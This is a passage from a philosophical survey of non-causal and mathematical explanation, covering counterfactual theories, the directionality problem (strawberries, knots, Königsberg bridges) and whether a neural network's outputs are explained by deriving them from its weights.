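In *Is There A Monist Theory of Causal and Noncausal Explanations?* (2016), Reutlinger argues that the counterfactual theory covers this explanation, and its conditions do seem to be met. Physicists can derive β from the pattern. The derivation treats the magnet as infinitely large, so it is only approximately true of real magnets, but they contain so many atoms that the difference hardly matters. Physicists can also work out what would happen if the magnet were two-dimensional. β would be 1/8, and halving the distance to the critical temperature would leave about 92% of the magnetism. Experimenters have found values of β close to 1/8 in crystals whose magnetic layers barely affect one another.

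This explanation is less clearly non-causal. Choosing a layered crystal over an ordinary one looks like an intervention, and Strevens could say that renormalisation removes the causal details that make no difference. But the counterfactual theory can accept the explanation whether or not it is causal.

### With and without interventions

Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, explores several ways of relaxing his own criteria, two of which correspond to kinds of non-causal explanation. In the first, no intervention on the explaining factor is possible. We can work out how the planets would orbit if space had four dimensions, but it makes little sense to speak of an experiment that adds a dimension. In the second, we can intervene on the factor, but its link to the outcome is mathematical or conceptual. A demolition crew can close a bridge in Königsberg, and it then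 follows mathematically that the walk is possible.

The second kind is a problem for Woodward's use of interventions to define causation. Emmerson (2021), in *A Defence of Manipulationist Noncausal Explanation*, discusses an example from Jaegwon Kim. When Socrates died from drinking hemlock, his wife Xanthippe became a widow. If his friend Crito had knocked the cup from his hand, Socrates would have lived and Xanthippe would not have been widowed. But Kim denied that the death caused the widowhood. Xanthippe became a widow at the moment Socrates died, however far away she was, and no causal influence travels instantly. Emmerson concludes that interventions can reveal non-causal dependence as well as causes. If so, Woodward's test for causation needs a further condition, for example that the link not be mathematical or conceptual.

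Saatsi and Pexton give a biological example of the first kind. By Kleiber's law, an animal's resting energy use B rises with its mass M according to

B ∝ M^(3/4)

An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses about 1,000 times as much energy, which means that energy use rises roughly as body mass to the power 3/4. If it rose in proportion to surface area, as one might expect, the exponent would be 2/3 and the heavier animal would use only about 460 times as much. Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 exponent from a model of networks such as blood vessels. They assumed that the network reaches the whole body, ends in capillaries of the same size in every species, and uses as little energy as possible to move the blood.

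A simplified version of the model shows where the exponent 3/4 comes from. Suppose each vessel splits into eight branches half as long, because a cube divides into eight cubes of half the width. To save energy, the branches together have the same cross-section as the vessel they came from. An animal with one extra level of branching has 8 times as many capillaries, so it uses energy 8 times as fast. Its main vessel is twice as long and has 8 times the cross-section, so that vessel holds 16 times as much blood, and the same is true of the vessels at each level below. In the model, mass is proportional to the volume of blood, so the larger animal is 16 times as heavy. Since 8 = 16^(3/4), the rate of energy use is proportional to mass to the power 3/4.

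In a flat organism, a vessel would need only four branches half as long, because four squares of half the width fill a square. An extra level of branching would multiply energy use by 4 and mass by 8. Since 4 = 8^(2/3), the exponent would be 2/3, and in d dimensions it is d/(d + 1). Saatsi and Pexton argue that the model explains the 3/4 exponent by showing how it depends on the number of dimensions, although nobody could manipulate the number of dimensions of all living things. Biologists dispute the model, so it may fail the truth condition. But if it is correct, it seems to explain the law as Saatsi and Pexton describe, while natural selection explains causally why animals have such efficient networks.

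Saatsi and Pexton drop the demand for interventions only for explanations of regularities. One of their reasons concerns a collection of containers, each holding one mole of gas at 10°C. The containers' volumes are inversely proportional to their pressures, about 23.5 litres at 100 kilopascals and half that at 200. If some of the containers are rigid steel bottles, we can't change their volumes by changing the pressure, but the gas law still seems to explain the regularity. Saatsi and Pexton keep the demand for explanations of particular facts, such as the length of one pendulum. They admit that this leaves them with different theories for regularities and particular facts, and that they haven't yet explained why the two should differ.

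### Dependence or independence?

The explanation of why magnets and fluids behave *alike* consists largely of information about what makes no difference. Woodward also considers dropping the requirement that explanations answer what-if questions, to allow explanations that rely on such information. This would concede more than giving up interventions, because the counterfactual theory would then no longer cover every explanation.

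In *Explanatory abstractions*, the philosophers Lina Jansson and Juha Saatsi argue that the concession is unnecessary. Suppose you know that 23 strawberries can't be divided into three equal shares, whatever they are made of and whatever the laws of nature, but you don't know whether any other number would work. It is doubtful that you can explain the mother's failure. If you then learn that 24 would have worked, you have a thin explanation, although you have learned nothing more about what makes no difference.

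Jansson and Saatsi also imagine a king of Königsberg who tries and fails to make a round tour, one that crosses every bridge exactly once and ends where it began. He can't afford more than two bridges between any two areas, which leaves a few hundred possible networks. Without using any mathematics, his servants test them all on models and find that a round tour is possible if and only if every area has an even number of bridges. This gives them a shallow explanation of the king's failure. Like Euler's explanation, theirs doesn't depend on the bridges' stone or the laws of physics. Jansson and Saatsi conclude that Euler's is deeper because it covers any number of areas and bridges, and so answers more what-if questions.

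Part of the difference seems to be that Euler's explanation includes the reason even numbers matter, which is that each visit to an area uses two bridges. If the servants had tested a million networks, they could have answered many more what-if questions and still not known that reason. Jansson and Saatsi can say that it is a further question why the servants' rule holds. But many people will feel that they don't really understand why the tour is impossible until someone answers that question.

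Their view works fairly well for magnets and fluids. The two behave alike because they share the features that β depends on, and they would behave differently if we changed one of those features in only one of them. We can't know this without knowing that the other details don't matter, so that information is part of the explanation even if it would explain nothing by itself.

### If 23 were divisible by 3

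In Reutlinger's theory, we vary the number of strawberries but keep the arithmetic fixed. One might object that the arithmetic was supposed to explain the mother's failure. If she failed because 23 is not divisible by 3, perhaps we should ask what would have happened if 23 had been divisible by 3.

It is hard to know what it would mean for 23 to be divisible by 3. Three times 7 is 21 and three times 8 is 24, so we would need a new whole number between 7 and 8, or a different kind of multiplication, and either would upset the rest of arithmetic. On the standard account of counterfactuals, which Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed, "if A were true, B would be true" means roughly that B holds in the possible situations most like ours in which A holds. When A is impossible, there are no such situations, so the counterfactual counts as true whatever B is. Unfortunately, this makes it true both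 that the mother would have succeeded if 23 were divisible by 3 and that she would have failed.

The philosophers Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley have tried to do better by changing as little of arithmetic as possible. They ask, for example, how cicadas would have evolved if 2 and 6 had also been factors of 13. Roski observes in *Metaphysical Explanations and the Counterfactual Theory of Explanation* that there is still no settled theory of such counterfactuals.

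Reutlinger doesn't need a counterfactual with different arithmetic to explain the strawberry example. His theory counts the arithmetic among the generalisations and requires only the circumstances to vary. Woodward likewise explains the field around a charged wire by varying the charge while holding Coulomb's law fixed.

This answer works when we ask about a particular mother's strawberries. But if we ask why 23 things can never form three equal groups, there are no circumstances to vary. Reutlinger considers a similar case, in which the fact that 1 + 1 = 2 explains why the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" is true. He says we could find a better account of counterfactuals about impossibilities, deny that this is an explanation, or admit that the theory doesn't cover it. He doesn't choose between these options, and leaves open whether the theory applies to proofs in pure mathematics. Admitting the limit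 would do little harm to a theory of scientific explanation, but it would mean giving up the claim that one theory covers all explanations.

### Back to deduction?

In 2004 the philosopher Peter Lipton considered widening the notion of causation to "determination", which would also cover non-causal explanations. He doubted that we could find such a notion, other than deduction, that we understood even as well as causation, and deduction would bring back the problems of Hempel's model. Reutlinger replies that counterfactual dependence is the notion Lipton wanted.

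Requiring counterfactual dependence is stricter than requiring only deduction, since it excludes the hexed salt. But Lipton's worry has some force in the mathematical cases. We know that the walk would be possible with six bridges because we can deduce it from Euler's theorem. The answers to what-if questions are therefore further deductions, and the theory in effect requires a pattern of deductions instead of one. In causal cases, the answers also have to match what an experiment would show. Without that requirement, we lose Woodward's reason for saying that the pendulum's length explains its period and not the reverse.

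*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) formally defines explanation for structures that specify which counterfactuals are true without using the equations of a causal model, and proves that this definition agrees with an established one when applied to causal models. So we can reason precisely about explanation in terms of counterfactuals. But the definition takes the true counterfactuals as given, and philosophers who disagree about the example of the 23 strawberries disagree partly about which counterfactuals are true.

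Roski raises a more technical problem. If we add to any good explanation the premise that everything is identical to itself, the enlarged explanans still meets all three conditions, although the new premise has nothing to do with the explanandum. Reutlinger could require that the deduction need every premise, as Hempel and Oppenheim required of laws. Roski objects that this would rule out explaining the truth of "grass is green and snow is white" by the truth of its two parts, because that deduction needs no generalisation. For explanations in science, the requirement seems harmless.

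Even genuine dependence may not be enough to explain. The number of people who take out mortgages depends on the interest rate, but it also depends on what goes on in each borrower's brain, and the second dependence might seem to make the first redundant. *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) takes up this challenge, which comes from Kim. It grants that counterfactuals can reflect a real dependence that is neither causal nor explanatory in its own right, so we still need to specify which kind of dependence explains. But it argues that being able to recover higher-level facts from lower-level ones isn't enough to replace the higher-level explanation. This seems right about mortgages, because a central bank couldn't use a list of brain states to predict the effect of a different interest rate unless someone also worked out how the brain states would change.

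### Roses, musicians and laws of nature

The counterfactual theory works well for the ambiguous sentence in *Non-causal Explanations in the Humanities*, "The mother of the boy and the girl will arrive soon". If the speaker had said "The girl and the mother of the boy will arrive soon", the sentence would have had only one possible grammatical structure and would not have been ambiguous.

Reutlinger also applies the counterfactual theory to metaphysics. On Lewis's view, the laws of nature are the generalisations in the best summary of everything that ever happens, meaning the one that best combines simplicity with information. The philosopher Barry Loewer holds that all the particular facts together explain which generalisations are laws. The facts don't cause the laws, but if they had been different enough, the best summary would have contained other generalisations, so the dependency condition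 is met. The truth condition is harder to check, because nobody knows all the particular facts or whether Lewis was right about laws. Reutlinger suggests that we may have to treat this as an explanation of how there could *possibly* be laws.

Roski thinks the theory fails on simpler cases. It can just about account for a rose that is red because it is scarlet. If the rose hadn't been scarlet, it would probably have been some other shade of red, but if it had been navy blue, it would not have been red, and the theory requires only one such counterfactual. According to Roski, the fact that Eric Clapton is a musician explains why there are musicians, but this case is harder for the theory because there would still be plenty of musicians if he weren't one. To get a world with no musicians, we have to suppose that Clapton isn't one and that nobody else is either.

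If the theory lets us add suppositions like that, it becomes trivial. The price of fish would then depend on the height of Everest, since if Everest had been lower and fish had been cheaper, fish would have been cheaper. Roski considers allowing only changes that stay close to the actual facts, but a world without musicians is surely too far from them.

A different restriction, varying only the circumstances the explanation cites, would help in science. Suppose a city has ten areas with an odd number of bridges. Closing one bridge leaves at least eight odd areas, so we would have to close four or more to make the walk possible. That is a big change, but it affects only the numbers of bridges, which the explanation cites. In the Clapton example, we have to change facts about everyone else, which the explanation doesn't cite. A defender of the theory could therefore keep the bridge explanation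 and deny that Clapton's profession alone explains why there are musicians. That is plausible enough, but the same restriction would also stop the prince's cannonball from explaining why the jar broke, because the sultan's mother stood ready with another cannonball. To handle backup causes, the theory needs something like Woodward's method of holding other factors fixed.

Roski concludes from these problems that counterfactual dependence is not common to all explanations. He suggests that explanations instead provide information about dependence relations, such as causation, that have a direction and obey general laws. This would cover the Clapton case, but so far it is more a list of requirements than a theory.

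### One theory, several theories, or only causes

The counterfactual theory has an advantage over the view that all explanation is causal, because it doesn't have to stretch the word "cause" as far as Skow does. Reutlinger proposes that dependence is causal only if, among other things, it has a direction in time, links distinct things and could have failed to hold. The dependence of the walk on the bridges could not have failed to hold, so it isn't causal on his proposal. Someone with a looser notion of cause, such as Woodward's original test, can call it causal, but we learn the same thing from Euler either way.

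Causal theorists still have a good argument, which is that nobody has said what gives non-causal explanations their direction. Kostić and Pincock (2026), in *Non-causal Explanations of Social and Biological Networks*, respond with an explanation from network theory that applies both to groups of people and to brains. They argue that two ways of making sense of this explanation are workable, one based on what the world is like and the other on the context of the question. If either succeeds, the causal theorists' argument fails, but that wouldn't give us a single theory of all explanation.

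Pluralists can accept nearly everything the counterfactual theory gets right. Lange, for example, accepts the what-if answers about the strawberries and denies only that they are what explains the result. The case of the king's servants counts against him, since they had an explanation before they had a theorem. But Euler's reasoning supports him, because its advantage over a million tests is that it shows why the tour must fail. For the scientific cases, it seems most reasonable to say that a good explanation must show dependence, and to leave open whether any explanation shows only that.

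## What gives a non-causal explanation its direction?

Equations and theorems allow inferences in both directions. We can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, yet the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. Causal theorists can say that the pole affects the shadow and not the reverse. But if arithmetic explains why a mother couldn't share 23 strawberries equally among her three children, regardless of the causes involved, then something other than causation must give that explanation its direction.

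### Turning the examples round

*The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* (Craver and Povich 2017) is the best-known statement of the problem. It reverses Lange's examples, which include a trefoil knot in a shoelace and an attempt to cross every bridge in Königsberg exactly once.

| | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | Mary has 23 strawberries. 23 is not divisible by 3. So she doesn't share them equally among her three children. | Mary shared her strawberries equally among her three children. 23 is not divisible by 3. So she didn't have 23. |
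| Knot | Terry has a trefoil knot. Nobody can untie a trefoil. So he fails to untie it. | Terry untied his knot. Nobody can untie a trefoil. So it wasn't a trefoil. |
| Bridges | The four areas have 5, 3, 3 and 3 bridges. The walk is possible only if none or two of the numbers are odd. So Marta fails. | Marta crossed every bridge exactly once. The walk is possible only if none or two of the numbers are odd. So the areas didn't have 5, 3, 3 and 3. |

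We reverse an example by swapping its first premise with its conclusion and denying both. If A and a theorem together entail B, then the theorem and the denial of B entail the denial of A, so the reversed argument is valid whenever the original is. Both arguments use the same theorem. Lange holds that these explanations work because mathematical facts are more necessary than causal laws, but the theorem is equally necessary in both arguments.

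Few people would accept the arguments on the right as explanations. If Mary had 24 strawberries, that is because she picked or bought 24. Her success in sharing them is an excellent reason to believe she didn't have 23, but it doesn't explain why she didn't. Hempel had already distinguished reasons for believing a fact from explanations of it.

Mary fails on the left and succeeds on the right, so these are not reversals in the simplest sense. From her failure alone we can infer only that her number wasn't a multiple of 3. Sometimes, though, we can infer an exact number. Suppose cicadas with a 7-year cycle coincide with a predator every 21 years. The predator's cycle must be 3 or 21 years, so if we know it isn't 21, it must be 3. The inference is certain, but the cycle lengths explain how often the animals meet, not the other way round.

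Explanations that appeal to chance have a direction too. If we throw a handful of chopsticks spinning into the air, we should expect more of them to be nearly horizontal than nearly vertical, because half of all directions lie within 30° of the horizontal and only about 13% lie within 30° of the vertical. If most of the chopsticks are upright, we can infer that they probably weren't thrown at random, but their being upright doesn't explain how they were thrown.

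Craver and Povich conclude that the direction comes from facts about the world. Mary's pile is the source of the children's shares, and the structure of a knot limits what anyone can do with it. They call such facts "ontic", a term that covers more than causes. For example, grains make up a pile of sand rather than causing it, and their masses explain the mass of the pile, although we could find the mass of one grain by subtracting the others from the total.

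So the argument shows that a theorem and a valid deduction are not enough for an explanation, but not that all explanations are causal. Craver and Povich suggest adding causes in some examples, such as the cicadas and the chopsticks, and the limits set by a structure in others, such as the knot and the bridges. They qualify most of these suggestions with "perhaps" and give no general rule for which relations can supply a direction.

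### Lange's reply

Lange answered in 2018 with a rule already in his account, that the circumstances an explanation cites must belong to the task or arrangement we are asking about. Terry's task is to untie a trefoil knot, so the trefoil belongs to the task. But if Terry succeeds in untying a knot, his success is not part of what makes that knot the kind of knot it is.

Someone might try to get round this by putting Terry's success into the question, as in "Why isn't the knot that Terry untied a trefoil?" Povich (2024), in *Rules to Infinity*, quotes Lange's analogy in response. If a friend asks you to bring some salt and adds that it is her favourite spice, you learn something about the salt, but you still have to bring the same thing. Similarly, the new question adds a fact about Terry's knot without changing what the knot consists of.

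This seems to deal with all three reversals in the table. Sharing the strawberries doesn't help make their number 23 or 24, and Marta's walk is not part of the bridges' layout.

Povich's answer, first published in 2020, is to rewrite the reversals so that they mention features of the arrangement instead of what somebody did. People can untie Terry's knot, and nobody can untie a trefoil, so Terry's knot isn't a trefoil. Königsberg's bridges permit the walk, so the areas don't have 5, 3, 3 and 3 bridges. We can do the same for Mary, whose strawberries three children could share equally. Povich thinks another of Lange's examples needs no rewriting. A double pendulum has at least four resting positions, so if Patty's pendulum has only two, it isn't a double pendulum. The number of resting positions already seems to be a feature of the pendulum.

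Lange told Povich that a knot consists of its pattern of crossings, and that whether anyone can untie it merely follows from the pattern. This is a sensible view of knots, and it also works for the bridges, the strawberries and the pendulum, whose resting positions follow from how somebody built it. But Lange's rule is about what we *understand* to be part of the arrangement, and people could decide to classify knots by whether they come undone. To rule this out, Lange needs a fact about what a knot really consists of, whatever the person asking has in mind. This fact about the world would give the explanation its direction, which is what Craver and Povich said was missing.

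Povich also offers reversals that would survive even this. Suppose Terry's lace has a Thistlethwaite knot, a complicated tangle that can be undone without cutting. Its pattern of crossings is as much a part of it as a trefoil's is, and we can again deduce that Terry doesn't have a trefoil. But it isn't clear that this is a bad explanation, since someone who wonders why such a tangle isn't a trefoil might find it helpful to learn that this pattern comes undone and a trefoil doesn't. In Povich's version for the bridges, they form a ring, with two at each area. We can see without Euler's theorem that 2, 2, 2 and 2 are not 5, 3, 3 and 3. So these examples are weaker objections to Lange than the ones about what people can untie or walk across.

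Lange's rule may also count too many explanations as mathematical. If the question already specifies the flagpole's height, the sun's angle and the straight path of light, only trigonometry is left to explain the shadow's length. Craver and Povich point out that this seems to turn an ordinary causal explanation into a distinctively mathematical one. Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) argue that Lange's supposedly mathematical explanations are essentially causal. In *Defending "Distinctively Mathematical" Scientific Explanations*, Lange (2025) replies that they have shown neither that his account turns every causal explanation that uses some mathematics into a mathematical one, nor that he relies on underhand changes to the question.

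### Changing the arithmetic

In Reutlinger's counterfactual theory, we imagine a different number of strawberries and leave the arithmetic alone. Povich, in *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*, does the opposite. The account is "narrow" because it builds the circumstances into the fact we want to explain, as Lange does. We ask why Mary failed to share *her 23 strawberries among her three children*, and then only the arithmetic is left to vary. Compare two counterfactuals:

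1. If 23 had been divisible by 3, Mary would have shared her 23 strawberries equally among her three children.
2. If 23 had been divisible by 3, Mary, who shared her strawberries equally among her three children, would have had 23.

The first seems true if Mary was trying to share her strawberries, but the second seems false. With 24 strawberries, she could have shared them equally whether or not 23 was divisible by 3, and the change in arithmetic wouldn't have reduced the number she had.

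The truth of such counterfactuals can depend on irrelevant details. If a bus had hit Terry before he touched his shoelace, he would have failed to untie his trefoil even if trefoils could be untied. And suppose that Terry likes trefoils best, but always buys laces tied in his favourite of the knots he can untie. Then if trefoils could be untied, the knot he untied would have been a trefoil.

Povich therefore starts with features of things, not with actions, and requires the dependence to hold in every possible situation in which the fact to be explained exists. For the knot, the pair becomes:

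1. If trefoils could be turned into plain loops, the trefoil in Terry's lace could be turned into a plain loop.
2. If trefoils could be turned into plain loops, the knot in Terry's lace, which can be turned into a plain loop, would be a trefoil.

Povich holds that the first is true in every such situation and that the second is false in some, for example when Terry has a Thistlethwaite knot. So the theorem explains why nobody can undo the trefoil in Terry's lace. It also explains why Terry failed, because that feature of the knot guarantees his failure.

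The second counterfactual is not as clearly false as it looks. Mathematicians count two knots as the same if one can be turned into the other without cutting. By that standard, if a trefoil could be turned into a plain loop, every knot that comes undone would be a trefoil, including Terry's. Povich could reply that "trefoil" here means a particular pattern of crossings, or that we should not let the imagined change spread so far. Povich has to limit such changes anyway. If 26 were divisible by 3, 23 would seem to be too, since it is 3 less, and Mary's failure would then depend on a fact about 26. Povich therefore changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they are.

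"Ontic" in the account's name refers to whatever makes the counterfactuals true. One of Povich's suggestions is that the knot in Terry's lace is an instance of an abstract mathematical object, the trefoil, much as a ripe tomato is an instance of redness. The lace has its features because the abstract trefoil has them, and not the reverse. This dependence is not causal, because an abstract trefoil doesn't do anything to a shoelace.

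But the relation runs from mathematics to the lace, whereas the reversals concern two facts about the lace itself. "No trefoil comes undone" and "nothing that comes undone is a trefoil" are the same theorem in different words. One lace can be an instance of the first and another lace an instance of the second, so being an instance doesn't tell us which column of the table explains the other. We have to use the counterfactuals for that, and to judge them we must decide what to keep fixed. With the strawberries, we keep the number in the bowl fixed and let the shares vary, and the natural reason is causal, since the shares came out of the bowl. With the knot, the pattern doesn't come before the possibility of undoing it, so we must have a different reason, which looks very like Lange's idea that the knot consists of the pattern.

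### Quasi-interventions

Jäntgen (2021), in *Facing asymmetry*, tries to keep as much as possible of Woodward's solution, which was to ask what would happen under an intervention. Jäntgen starts with a suggestion Woodward made about the stability of planetary orbits. Given assumptions about gravity and motion, physicists can derive the stability of orbits from the number of dimensions of space, as Ehrenfest did, or the number of dimensions from the stability. According to Woodward, people who think the dimensions explain the stability assume that the number of dimensions could vary independently of the laws of gravity and motion, while the stability of orbits could not.

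Jäntgen shows that independence is not enough to give an explanation its direction. Sawing a piece off a flagpole changes its shadow independently of the sun's position, so the height would still seem to depend on the shadow. To exclude this, Jäntgen brings back Woodward's condition that whatever changes one thing may affect a second only through the first.

A quasi-intervention meets this condition and the condition of independence, but the change need only depend on it counterfactually, not be caused by it. Altering the number of dimensions in a calculation can therefore count as a quasi-intervention, although nobody could alter the number of dimensions of space.

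The condition fails when the link is mathematical. If we remove a bridge from Königsberg, changing the layout and making the walk possible are the same change, so we don't do one by means of the other. Jäntgen therefore exempts mathematical links from the condition, and any way of changing the layout will do.

The direction then has to come from elsewhere, and Jäntgen gets it from the requirement that the explaining fact fix the fact it explains. Having 23 strawberries fixes that three children can't share them equally. Their being unable to share equally doesn't fix the number, which could also be 22 or 25. So the number explains the impossibility, and not the other way round. Craver and Povich's reversal also fails the requirement that the outcome depend on what explains it. If Mary's strawberries had been impossible to share equally, it wouldn't follow that she had 23.

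This involves no causation, but the result depends on how we describe the pile. Suppose we say only that Mary's number is not a multiple of 3. This fact fixes that the children can't have equal shares, and the reverse also holds, so on Jäntgen's theory each fact now explains the other. This is awkward because the new description is in one way better. It leaves out everything about the number 23 that made no difference, as Strevens and Woodward recommend, and a theory of explanation shouldn't lose the direction when the explanation improves. Jäntgen acknowledges that the direction can change with the description and leaves open whether this is plausible.

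Jäntgen's account still relies openly on causation in causal cases such as the flagpole. It treats ordinary interventions as a special kind of quasi-intervention, and we know that a wall between the sun and a flagpole would change only the shadow because we know how walls, light and poles affect one another. The definition of a quasi-intervention also mentions other things that "explain" the outcome, so we need to recognise some explanations before we can apply it. That may be harmless in practice, as Woodward's use of "cause" was, but it means that we can't use quasi-interventions alone to establish which way explanations run.

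### Do they all need a direction?

Craver and Povich's problem arises only if explanations of natural facts always have a direction. Reutlinger leaves open the possibility that some non-causal explanations have no direction. According to Jäntgen, Reutlinger treats Euler's explanation this way when we describe the bridges only as meeting or not meeting Euler's condition.

The idea is easiest to accept where no events are involved. In the model of blood vessels, three dimensions correspond to an exponent of 3/4 and no other. Jäntgen is unsure whether people have any firm intuition about which explains which, and Saatsi and Pexton also allow this explanation to run both ways. Physicists may disagree about stable orbits and dimensions for a similar reason. According to Woodward, some think the stability of orbits explains why space has three dimensions, and perhaps no evidence could settle who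 is right.

It is much harder to believe that Euler's explanation of the Königsberg bridges has no direction. If it had none, the town would have had too many areas with an odd number of bridges *because* nobody could complete the walk. But the town had those areas because of where people built the bridges, and the builders weren't thinking about walks. If they had been, their plan would have explained the arrangement. Similarly, if Mary bakes 24 biscuits so that her three children can have equal shares, her plan explains the number of biscuits, as the owner's plan explained the height of the tower in van Fraassen's story.

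So a theory that gives up direction for exponents and dimensions still needs a source of direction for bridges and strawberries. The main accounts compare as follows:

| Account | What supplies the direction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Nothing in the logic; Hempel left it to people's practical interests | The shadow explains the flagpole |
| Unification | The best system derives shadows from poles and not poles from shadows | Newton's mechanics unifies the planets' motions equally well forwards and backwards in time |
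| Causation | Causes explain their effects | Offers no direction where the explanation doesn't work by citing causes |
| Intervention | Changing one thing changes the other, but not the reverse | A change can't work only "by way of" the first thing when the link is mathematical |
| Lange's account | The explaining circumstances are part of the task or arrangement | Needs a fact about what an arrangement really consists of |
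| Counterfactual theory | Nothing in its basic form; Povich adds instances of mathematical objects, and Jäntgen adds quasi-interventions | Depends on what we keep fixed, or on how we describe the facts |

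## Is a neural network explained once its outputs can be derived?

A trained neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little until most of the outputs are right. Engineers choose the layout of the network and the training procedure, but not the individual weights.

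Here is a network, small enough to check by hand, that finds the larger of two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and 63. Its only unit calculates h, which is a − b, or zero if a − b is negative. The output is h + b. Given 7 and 4, the unit calculates 7 − 4 = 3, and the output is 3 + 4 = 7. These two calculations are a complete trace of the computation, and they prove that the output is 7.

Anyone who has the weights can write the same kind of proof for any network, though for a large one it may run to billions of lines. This makes networks a good test of Hempel's view that we explain a fact by deducing it. When we can't explain something in nature, we usually lack some of the laws or facts we would need to derive it. With a network we lack nothing, yet people who have all the weights still say they don't know why it behaves as it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy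 of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. ("Mechanistic interpretability" is research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact.)

### The forecast and the frost

Scientists also use networks to learn about the world, and explaining why a network predicted a frost is different from explaining the frost. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart 2025) discusses a set of 32 networks that forecast global weather. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, although the researchers who trained them used almost no knowledge of meteorology.

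Beisbart reconstructs such a forecast as an argument with two premises. The first is that the atmosphere is now in a certain state, and the second is that its later states depend on its earlier ones in the way the network's function describes. It follows that there will be a frost tomorrow. If the frost arrives, this argument doesn't obviously explain it, because the second premise isn't a known law and we can't tell whether it describes any causes. In a conventional simulation, the premises include the Navier-Stokes equations, which physicists also use to explain how many other fluids flow.

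Beisbart allows that a network might contain an explanation of the weather, but thinks the people who trained it usually can't tell whether it does. In one study, researchers found Newton's law of gravitation in a network they had trained on the orbits of the planets. But they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network beforehand, so Beisbart calls this a case of "explanation in, explanation out".

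To explain why the network *predicted* a frost, we no longer need a doubtful premise about the atmosphere, because the function certainly describes the network, whether or not it also describes the weather. The derivation is therefore much more plausible as an explanation of the forecast than of the frost.

### Too complicated to explain?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that we can already explain what networks do. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time in tests. To give a DN explanation of why it graded a certain image as dense, we list the pixel values, the network's layout and every weight. We then add the rule that an image goes to the most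 probable grade, and the result follows deductively.

Erasmus and colleagues think three other accounts apply equally well to neural networks. For an inductive-statistical explanation, we cite the training procedure and data, which make it probable that the network's answers are accurate. To apply Salmon's causal-mechanical account, we treat the layers' operations as causal processes and the signals between them as interactions. The "new mechanists", such as Craver, explain a phenomenon by describing parts whose activities regularly produce it. In a network, these parts are units and layers, which receive and send signals.

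The general argument is that making an explanation more complex doesn't stop it from being an explanation. If we replace one law in a deduction with fifty laws that together entail it, the deduction is harder to follow but just as valid. A mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. According to Erasmus and colleagues, complexity reduces our understanding, which depends on more than the explanation itself. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into a more understandable one, and think that many calls for explainable AI are really calls for interpretation.

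The argument depends on whether the accounts of explanation it relies on are correct. Erasmus and colleagues accept, for example, that a DN explanation of why salt dissolves is still an explanation, though a markedly worse one, after we add a remark about hexing. Most of Hempel's critics took such cases to show that his conditions are not sufficient for an explanation. If the critics are right, a derivation of the mammogram's grade can meet those conditions without explaining the grade.

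Complexity does matter on Kitcher's account, which favours systems that derive many conclusions from few patterns of argument. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts what Erasmus and colleagues say about their four accounts but argues that networks fail Kitcher's. Prasetya treats the information about the weights as a huge set of premises, and a network of this type has about 11 million weights. The conclusions, however, are all about breast density. Joining the premises with "and" wouldn't help, though Prasetya allows that deriving the weights from a few principles would.

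This verdict depends on how we count patterns. Kitcher's patterns have blanks to fill in, as when a Newtonian fills in a mass and a position for every planet. If a network's weights also just fill blanks, then "multiply, add, and replace negative totals with zero" is a single pattern that covers networks for mammograms, weather and much else. Networks would then be highly unified, which is no easier to believe than the original verdict. Beisbart considers a similar pattern, in which only the function changes from one network to the next, and finds the resemblance too superficial to unify anything. That seems right, but it is hard to explain why using Kitcher's three criteria.

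Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" stands for "explainable AI"), objects to applying any of these accounts to complex networks. If an explanation is whatever produced the output, every output trivially has one. If it is a true account that somebody can give, Páez thinks often nobody can give one. One reason is that many different settings of the weights would produce equally good predictions, so we can't verify which setting produced a given output.

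This is a fair complaint from a patient, or from a hospital that has bought the system without access to its weights. It doesn't apply to the people who trained the network, because they can read the weights. Other weights might have worked just as well, but these people can still see which ones the network uses.

Páez objects, more convincingly, that the weights are not laws. Hempel denied that a finite list of particular facts could count as a law, and a list of weights is a list of particular facts about one artefact. A defender could look for the law elsewhere. Calculating a function's result for given numbers takes only arithmetic, but a hospital screen displaying the word "dense" is a physical event, and to derive that we need laws about electrical circuits. If we add them, we have a proper DN explanation. But the same laws would apply if the network had learned to recognise cats, so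 they have little to do with what puzzled us.

Páez also thinks that talk of causes between a network's units is only an analogy, because the steps are mathematical. Páez concludes that we should stop asking for explanations of networks and aim for understanding, which people show by what they can do with a system. For example, someone who understands the mammogram network can say how its answer would change if the image were different.

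### Valid but poor

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a middle position. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they accept that the trace of a computation is a valid explanation of the output. It refers to real parts of the network, goes step by step from input to output, and has consequences we can test. But they deny that it is a good explanation, and they propose a list of virtues for ranking valid explanations. They take the virtues from Bayesian statistics and from the work of Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and Hempel. The main ones are as follows:

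| Virtue | What it requires | Does the trace have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fitting the observed behaviour | Yes |
| Precision | Making definite predictions that could fail | Yes |
| Consistency | Containing no contradictions | Yes |
| Simplicity | Being short, or positing few things | No |
| Unification | Accounting for many observations together | No |
| Fruitfulness | Predicting new observations | No |
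| Being hard to vary | Getting worse if we change any part of it | No |
| Lawfulness | Using general principles | No |

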